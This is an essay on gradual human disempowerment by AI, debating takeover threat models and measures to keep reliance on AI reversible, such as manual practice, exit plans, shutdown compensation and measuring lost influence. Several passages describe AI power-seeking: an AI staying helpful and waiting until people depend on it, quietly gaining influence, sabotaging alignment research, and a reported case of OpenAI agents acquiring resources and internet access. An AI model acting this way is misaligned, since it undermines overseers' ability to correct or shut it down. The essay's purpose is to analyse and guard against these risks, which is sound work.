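AI also depends on people. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power plants that supply AI systems with electricity and replace the parts that break. The chips these systems run on last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few companies at each step, in different parts of the world. Much of the knowledge needed to make them exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

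AI Impacts concludes that an AI with long-term goals would take an enormous risk by killing everyone, because its survival would then depend on skills it had never tested. It could test them first, but people would find it much easier to notice an AI making its own chips than to tell whether it was lying about its aims. One reader replied that this overstates the AI's difficulties by ignoring obvious ways to reduce them, such as stockpiling chips or running fewer copies of the AI to make the chips last.

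The argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI would suddenly massacre people, but a weaker reason to think people would keep their influence. An AI that wanted only more power would need engineers to keep coming to work, and most would do so for their wages. The engineers would have leverage only if they were prepared to stop work together.

Power workers could act fastest, by cutting off data centres while leaving everyone else connected. A strike by chipmakers would take years to have much effect. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, only about a sixth would wear out in the first year.

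Capable robots would weaken people's bargaining position. AI Impacts thinks that robots as good with their hands as humans would greatly reduce an AI's need for people, though the robots would still have to learn each skill. If robots did 99 of 100 essential steps in the supply chain, the workers who did the last one could still halt production, but a small group is easier to buy off or replace. Once robots could do every step, including repairing one another, people would have no essential work left to withhold, and Butler's reassurance that machines need people would no longer apply.

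People might lose control well before machines can do without their work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, which defends a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, quotes a researcher posting as davidad who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years, but human extinction only after 10 to 20, because robotics is difficult. In the years between, people would be unable to change course even though machines still depended on them.

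Governments that need their people have mostly kept them alive, even when they treated them terribly. The famines under Stalin and Mao were exceptions, killing millions of people whose labour the state relied on.

### Would people still own the wealth?

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who could no longer earn a wage might still have power as owners. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, who can have AI invest it for them.

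Even if AI systems earned wages, Davidson expects they would save little. People can copy an AI cheaply, and the copies would compete for work until their pay barely covered the cost of the computing power they ran on. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give it to people.

One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the same reasoning would imply companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs. But some companies do earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting lead.

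The co-author also thought AI income would be hard to tax, because an AI running a business could disguise its own consumption as a business expense. Suppose the business earned $100 million, spent $90 million on computers that mostly served the AI's ends, and reported a profit of $10 million. A 50% tax would raise $5 million instead of $50 million. Davidson agreed that this could shift the economy towards what AI systems prefer.

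Kulveit's own reply was that property rights seem stable in Britain and the US but depend on the state to enforce them. A co-author added that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position and would depend much more on the state treating them well.

People can also own something without controlling it. Kulveit points out that Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects taxes in the King's name, though the King has hardly any say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money. Anthropic's new shareholders have almost no power to direct the company they partly own. Davidson himself suggests that people could stay competitive by letting their AI make money with no oversight, in which case they would receive the profits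 while the AI decided what the economy produced.

Davidson is right that humanity could lose its wages and still be rich. People who own very little would benefit only if someone shared that wealth with them. He suggests that the government could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. They would then not need a new government payment every year, but they would still need the government to protect their investments.

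### Would the people at the top lose power too?

Davidson thinks power concentration is more likely than all humans losing control. A state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to look after them, much like a rentier state, but its leaders still hold office. He guesses that all humans losing power to aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

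Kulveit replied that the people nominally in charge of a state or large company often serve it more than they control it. If a government's AI served the institution as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever the AI recommended. He gave the British monarchy as an example of power that has become only formal. If the AI served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that change.

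Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to others. The monarchy shows that someone can keep an office without its power, but it's poor evidence that leaders wouldn't notice losing theirs.

Davidson expects truthful AI advisers to warn leaders in time. Kulveit's co-authors doubted that this would be enough, because leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them. One co-author imagined a leader accepting a deal in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and then his AI takes over. He might accept it even if he understood it perfectly. Leaders who accepted such deals would gain an advantage over those who refused, and this would put pressure on the others to accept too. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also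 have to agree on how to share the benefits, and there may be no obviously fair way to do so.

Davidson conceded that advisers might not give enough warning of a future that was comfortable but much worse than it could have been. He still found it hard to see why a few powerful people who knew they were about to lose everything couldn't agree to prevent it. That part of his case is persuasive, so power concentration seems the more likely danger if AI is aligned, though most people would lose their influence either way.

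### When one part of society weakens another

People who lose influence over the economy might try to use the state to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could move the problem elsewhere instead of solving it. For example, an income paid from taxes on AI would make people less dependent on employers but more dependent on the government.

The same problem arises with culture, because a state that protected people from harmful AI-made media would gain more control over what they saw and believed. Giving voters more power over the state would guard against this, but if AI had already changed what voters wanted, the state would act on those changed preferences.

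Davidson thinks people with money would still shape culture, because they would decide what to watch and read. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. He believes anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan influence very rich Americans, even though the people writing the posts have little money. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI that produced the culture. Human ownership may not help much, since owners already publish misleading headlines when doing so makes money.

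Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can pass harmful influence to one another as easily as good influence. For example, a company can use its wealth to weaken a law, and the weaker law can make the company wealthier. Davidson asked why the three wouldn't keep one another healthy, given that they are fairly healthy now. A co-author answered that they might, but that they could easily harm one another instead.

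The answer also depends on how strongly the three areas affect one another. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each point they lose in one area makes them lose a quarter of a point in each of the other two. The first loss leads to another 5 points of losses, then 2.5, and so on, so the total loss approaches 20 points. If each point lost instead makes them lose half a point in each of the other two, every round adds another 10 points of losses until people have no influence left.

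Gains in influence would spread the same way, so strong links would also make early reform more valuable. But nobody has measured these links, so the argument shows only that a small loss of influence could become total.

### How much depends on the AI

Davidson and Kulveit disagree partly about what counts as aligned AI. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI did what its developers wanted and approved of, and resolved conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Davidson would worry much less about AI like that than about AI that seeks power.

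If AI serves its users well, their dependence on it mainly strengthens its owner. The AI company in the earlier example gained $15 million a year when the hospital's staff lost their skills. A company or government that controlled the AI everyone relied on could demand much more than money.

People could also lose control of obedient AI without anyone intending it. Mowshowitz argues that people who let AI act freely would outcompete those who stayed in charge. The economy would fill with AI systems competing to carry out instructions such as "make the most money", and nobody would control the result. Governments could try to limit this competition, but Mowshowitz doubts that countries unable to agree on a pause in developing AI could agree on how to use it. Dependence would make agreement harder, since the limits could reduce the income people lived on.

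Dependence probably matters most when AI is mildly misaligned, because people may then have good reasons to leave a fault alone. Suppose a hospital's AI favours treatments whose results are easy to measure, and so saves 195 patients a week instead of 200. Fixing it would mean switching it off for four weeks. If the staff could save 100 a week by themselves, 95 × 4 = 380 more patients would die during the repair. The repaired AI would save five more a week, so it would take 76 weeks to make up for those deaths. If the staff could save only 60 a week, it would take 108 weeks.

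Managers who had to justify the repair after one year would leave the fault alone in both cases. In practice, the supplier could often fix a copy while the original kept running, so no one would die. Dependence keeps a fault from being fixed mainly when the repair requires a shutdown or when someone profits from the fault.

Many small faults could add up to something much worse. Davidson imagines an extreme case in which people must use AI to compete with one another, even though it gives them less than 1% of the value it produces and diverts the rest to its own ends.

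But Davidson doubts that misalignment would stay at a middling level for long. Fairly well-aligned AI would help researchers improve its alignment, while badly misaligned AI might sabotage their work, in which case it would be seeking power. Some AI might do neither and simply aim for good scores, but he thinks people would probably notice.

A co-author answered that researchers might know how to build well-aligned AI while firms kept using a flawed version because it performed better. This is a strong reply, because switching to the safer version might still mean giving up performance, even after further research. How much this matters depends on how much would be lost. A regulator could require a safer version that was 2% slower without much complaint, but a hospital would have a serious reason to object to one that saved half as many patients.

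If an AI seeks power, people's dependence on it can prevent them from shutting it down, even if that dependence did not cause the danger. The AI would already be running hospitals, banks and factories, and the people who needed it would resist a shutdown. An early form of power-seeking has already appeared. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that worked together in mid-2026 to acquire resources and internet access. OpenAI could pause its most capable models in September without taking ChatGPT away from anyone, but a pause would have been much harder if hospitals had been running on those models.

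Dependence would decide the outcome only if the AI could do great harm but people could still stop it by acting together. People could stop a weaker AI before it did much damage, and an AI that could defeat every army wouldn't need human defenders. An AI between these extremes would have good reason to be helpful and wait, because over time people would rely on it more, and better robots would let it rely on people less. The best time to stop it would therefore be early, when people would have the least evidence against it.

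### Do they defend the AI or its owners?

Investors defend an AI company because they expect its models to make money for it. If a model stopped obeying the company, it would be worthless to them, and they would probably want it shut down. An AI that openly rebelled could therefore quickly lose many of its defenders, while one that gained influence quietly and still earned money would keep them.

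It also matters who is trying to stop the AI. If a regulator orders a shutdown and the company resists, people who defend the company are also defending the AI. If the company decides to shut the AI down, they may have to choose between the two. The users who protested over GPT-4o were defending a model against its owner, and they eventually lost.

An owner's power to switch off an AI is a safeguard if the owner is willing to use it. But if everyone needs the AI, that same power makes it dangerous for only a few people to control it.

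### Should people ever hand decisions to AI on purpose?

Davidson raises the possibility that giving up control could be good. He thinks humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could make better decisions, so refusing to hand over control to it "could be a grave mistake". He writes that letting humans make big decisions in such a future might seem like letting a ten-year-old make them. Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI would be aligned to, since an AI that served a president would make very different decisions from one that served the state.

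People in the AI industry began to argue about this publicly in the autumn of 2026. In an October lecture, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, urged people to reject a "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said people in the industry accept this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In November, he published an essay based on the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view, not OpenAI's.

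Some people favour handing control to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" if people were satisfied it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that people could ever be sure of this, and asks where most of humanity would have consented to such a regime, or what democracy would mean under it.

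The dispute grew on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Its supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. On this view, refusing to hand over control could be unethical if AI were better at curing diseases or preventing disasters.

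Executives at rival companies objected. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Dario Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used.

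Amodei distinguished governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thought more freedom for AI in such tasks was "clearly desirable in many cases", but that he would consider limits where automation threatened jobs or where AI built its own successors with too little supervision. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him on this.

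The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his remarks from February, when he said of life-critical and safety-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. These remarks don't necessarily contradict his denial, since people could let AI choose hospital treatments without letting it govern the country. Mills also reports that he said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

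Critics were not satisfied. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted to replace people with machines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies have no better plan than a handover, though they know people don't want one. He finds every alternative at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

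People could also hand over control without choosing to. A ministry might start by using AI to decide a few applications for housing benefit and end up using it to decide a million. Each decision is a single task, but together they determine who gets a home. Ministers would still be governing if they could change the rules and their officials could tell whether the AI had followed them. If only another AI could tell, it would be much harder to maintain Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task.

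## What would keep reliance reversible?

People can rely on AI and still keep the option of giving it up. A hospital can keep its staff practiced at working without AI, plan how to replace a faulty system, and watch for signs that it is losing control of its own work. A government can arrange to compensate the people a shutdown would hurt. Most of these precautions cost money every year and help only if something goes wrong.

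### Practice without AI

Airlines have long experience of keeping people ready to take over from a machine. Airliners fly on automation about 90% of the time, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate cited in the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). When the automation fails, the pilots have to fly by hand.

Practice seems to preserve manual flying skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Recent practice was a better predictor of their accuracy than total experience. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but lack of practice is the most likely reason.

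Mental skills may need more practice than physical ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with various aids switched off. The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well, though only two ever practised with all the main aids off. They had more trouble noticing failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. The study was small, but it is a bad sign for keeping reliance on AI reversible, because AI mostly takes over mental work.

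People also can't reliably judge how much skill they have lost. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study of 30 airline pilots who believed they were still highly skilled but flew every manoeuvre below the standard for their licence. A hospital that wanted to know whether its staff could manage without AI would therefore have to test them.

Regulators have found it easier to recommend manual flying practice than to ensure it happens. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA still didn't know whether airlines had done so. The FAA's rule *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* now requires airlines to train pilots in manual handling, but practice on ordinary flights remains voluntary. Guidance from the FAA (2022) encourages pilots to fly whole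 departures and arrivals by hand. Europe's regulator, EASA, is more cautious about practice with passengers on board, and its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) notes that some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing.

Airlines pay for training in manual flying but see little return because accidents are so rare. Pilots also have a reason to avoid practice. Many worry that monitoring software will flag their small errors when they fly by hand, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press report on a survey of just over 20 airlines. The least experienced pilots practise least. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that a working group of the UN's aviation agency also found many pilots too reliant on automation.

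Aviation is therefore good evidence that practice works, but it gives little reason to think that voluntary advice gets people to practice enough. Still, flying has become much safer as automation has spread, so imperfect skills may be good enough when failures are rare and brief, which a long AI shutdown would not be.

It is also unclear how much practice people would need. In the model by Park and colleagues, doing a fifth of tasks without AI raises average skill by 92%, but only from 16% of its maximum to 31%. To keep more than half of the maximum, people would have to do about 40% of their tasks unaided.

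Park and colleagues put the loss of productivity on days without AI at about 20%, so going without it one day in five would reduce total output by 4%. The loss would be much greater in the hypothetical hospital, where AI doubles the number of lives saved. One day a week without AI there would mean about 14 more deaths a week (100 ÷ 7), which no hospital could justify as training.

The hospital could avoid most of those deaths by having doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This would take doctors' time, but the AI could still catch their mistakes. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* draws a similar lesson from aviation and recommends that surgeons maintain their ability to work without AI and take periodic assessments.

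Power and water companies also need equipment that people can work by hand. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power within hours, because the switches still worked manually and the staff knew how to use them. Customers would pay for the manual equipment and trained staff through their bills. Competition is less of an obstacle here than in most industries, because a local grid usually has no rival that could charge less by dropping this backup.

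### Exit plans

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to leave without disrupting their business or harming their customers. To prepare, they must identify alternatives, write a plan for moving the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, and test that plan.

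The exit rule covers the loss of a particular supplier. A bank could comply by arranging to switch from one AI company to another, but that wouldn't help if all of them failed or a government shut them all down. The Act also requires firms to prepare for severe disruptions and to consider whether they depend too much on one supplier. A regulator could use those duties to ask how a bank would operate without any AI supplier, but the Act doesn't specifically require banks to be able to do so.

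A written plan can also make a firm feel safer than it is. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that human oversight counts as a fallback only if the firm employs enough people who can still do the work without AI and who rehearse doing it. If a bank has scrapped its manual process or let it deteriorate, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional", even if the bank still has it on record.

Shelby also points out that AI can fail without stopping. A model that approves loans may keep producing decisions promptly while they get steadily worse, for example because the bank has started lending to a different kind of customer. A backup plan triggered only by an outage would not start in this case. The bank has to check the decisions themselves and set a limit in advance on how many bad ones it will accept. Such checks matter even more with a misaligned AI, which could do harm while appearing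 to work perfectly.

Exit plans cost money, which gives competing firms a reason to neglect them. A bank whose AI answers most customer queries can save money by shrinking its call centre until the staff could no longer take over. The EU rule is less than two years old, and Shelby's framework is a proposal illustrated with invented cases, so there is little evidence yet of how well either works. The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude even though rival models were ready, which suggests that firms should expect delays.

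### What a bank would need for a week without AI

One of Shelby's examples is a financial firm that uses AI to answer customers, watch for suspicious payments and read new customers' documents. The figures below are invented, but they give a rough idea of what it would cost such a firm to be ready for a week without AI.

Suppose the bank once employed 500 people to answer customers, at £40,000 a year each. AI now handles 80% of queries and 100 people handle the rest, which saves £16 million a year. During a week without AI, the bank would answer only urgent queries, about half the total. That would take 250 people, so the bank would be 150 short.

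| What the bank needs | How it stays ready | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 more people to answer urgent queries | Staff from other departments practise one day a month | £330,000 |
| A way to spot suspicious payments | It keeps the old rule-based system and five specialists to update it | £400,000 |
| 50 people to review the payments that system flags | Staff from other departments practise one day a month | £110,000 |
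| Checks on new customers | None: it accepts no new customers that week | Nothing in advance |

The reserve costs about £840,000 a year in total, or 5% of what the bank saves on customer service. Employing the 150 extra people full time would cost £6 million instead of £330,000, raising the total to about 40% of the saving.

The cheap version works only if other departments can spare staff. If those departments had lost their AI too, they might need everyone they had. Borrowed staff also couldn't stay away from their own jobs for a year. A reserve like this gives the bank time to repair its AI or change supplier, but it would not keep the bank running through a lasting AI shutdown.

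The British bank TSB botched a move to a new computer system in 2018. Many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks, and the failure cost TSB about £330 million. If a week without AI cost as much, spending £840,000 a year on the reserve would be worthwhile if it prevented one such loss in 400 years. A smaller bank would have less to lose, but the reserve would still look cheap compared with the loss it could prevent.

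Banks have less reason to prepare for a failure that hits all of them. TSB lost customers to its rivals, but if every bank lost its AI in the same week, unhappy customers would have nowhere better to go. Each bank would lose less business, even though the public would suffer more. Regulators would probably have to require banks to prepare for it.

### Making a shutdown easier to accept

Good preparation reduces what people would lose in a shutdown, and governments could compensate them for some of the remaining losses. Germany did this when it decided in 2020 to close its coal power stations by 2038. It promised coal regions up to €40 billion, agreed to pay two mining and power companies more than €4 billion, and supported older workers until they could retire. The money probably made the closures easier to accept, but so did the 18 years' notice, which would be far too long to wait before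 shutting down a dangerous AI.

Taxpayers would pay this compensation, and promising it could make dependence worse. Firms that expect a rescue can save money by keeping no fallback, then undercut competitors that keep one. A government could avoid this by paying full compensation only to firms that had recently passed a test of working without AI.

People who live on AI profits would be harder to compensate. Suppose a woman receives $20,000 a year from a public fund that owns only AI companies, and a shutdown would cut her payment by 80% for a year, or $16,000. If AI shares made up only a tenth of the fund and its other investments kept their value, she would lose $1,600. At the regulators' figure of $10 million per life, she would accept the larger loss if the shutdown reduced her risk of death by at least one in 625. With the mixed fund, a reduction of one in 6,250 would be enough.

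A mixed fund gives up some profit if AI companies do better than the rest of the market, so voters may object to it. It also protects people only while much of the economy can run without AI. If AI did most of the work everywhere, almost any investment would lose value in a shutdown.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and spending part of the proceeds to keep people working in key sectors. The firms that gain from AI would then pay for this human reserve. But a shutdown would cut off the tax revenue just when the reserve was most needed, so the government would have to save some of the money in advance.

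Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that restrain AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs firms, the more they gain by getting around it. The measures would also be much less effective unless most countries adopted them.

Conflict-of-interest rules cost much less. An official who owns shares in an AI company should not decide whether to switch off its models. US law already bars executive branch officials from working on matters that affect their investments, though it allows waivers and exempts the president. Officials may have to sell shares or stay out of decisions. This could make it harder for governments to hire people who understand the technology, since many of them own such shares and AI companies also want to hire them.

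These rules can't remove a government's own stake. A finance minister with no investments would still worry about losing tax revenue from AI. It would help if a body that doesn't depend on that revenue could order a shutdown, much as the Texas grid operator could cut power without asking politicians. Nobody has tested such an arrangement with AI.

### Measuring what people have lost

People might lose influence too slowly to notice, so Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure it. In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions AI mostly makes and how much money it spends without supervision. In culture, they would measure how much popular content people create and how common close relationships with AI are. In politics, they would measure how complex laws are, as a rough guide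 to whether people can understand them, and how large a part AI plays in courts, policymaking and security.

Some of these would be hard to interpret. Tax law was difficult to follow long before anyone drafted it with AI. A manager who approves whatever an AI recommends might still appear in the statistics as the person who decided. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging how well an institution serves people. They also leave open the point at which a loss of influence becomes critical.

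*Memetic Capture* (2026) turns the cultural measures into an index with four parts:

- how much culture people produce, as opposed to AI
- how far people control what gets recommended
- how much of their social time people spend with other people
- how varied AI-made culture is compared with human culture

The second part counts a recommendation system as having human oversight only if someone has the authority to overrule it and does so often enough. This guards against reviewers who approve everything, but it could also push reviewers to reject good recommendations to meet a quota. The fourth part gives full marks to AI culture that is at least as varied as human culture, even if people had no say in it. The index is a proposal, and its usefulness will depend on whether people act on a low score.

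Hospitals, banks and power companies could measure dependence more simply and directly by holding drills and reporting how much of their normal service they managed without AI. If a hospital managed 50% one year and 40% three years later, its managers would know that its ability to work without AI was declining. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) supports the general idea, since it treats changes in people's abilities as something researchers should measure over time.

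Firms would pay most of the cost of these drills, and those with poor results would want to hide them from customers and investors. A regulator could publish industry averages and keep each firm's results private. It should also not punish people for mistakes in a drill, because they may then avoid practice, as the pilots do.

### Is a human reserve worth keeping?

The strongest objection to all this is that delay and practice also harm people. If the hospital waited to adopt AI until it had built up a reserve, about 430 more people would die for each month it waited. The money for a reserve could instead go to vaccines or more ambulances, which would certainly save people, while the reserve might never be needed.

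A human reserve also makes less difference as AI improves. If AI saves 200 patients a week, having staff who can save 100 of them without it, instead of 60, reduces the weekly deaths from a shutdown from 140 to 100, or by 29%. If AI saves 1,000, the same skills reduce the deaths from 940 to 900, or by 4%. Those 40 lives matter just as much in the second case, but they would hardly affect the decision to shut the AI down.

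By then, the better reserve might be an older AI that people had studied for years. If it could save 700 patients a week, switching to it would mean losing 300 lives a week instead of 900. The hospital would need its own copy on separate computers, because companies retire old models. It would also need good evidence that the older AI didn't share the newer one's fault. A less capable AI should be easier to check.

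People don't need to keep every skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* argues for "governable dependence", in which people let some abilities go but keep those their role still requires, such as supervising AI, challenging it and recovering from its failures. In an emergency, few people would need to write marketing emails by hand, but enough would need to know how to keep water, power and food supplies running, because without those no society could survive a shutdown long enough to rebuild anything else.

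The ability to supervise may be harder to keep than the ability to run a pump, because people learn to supervise largely by doing the work that AI takes over.
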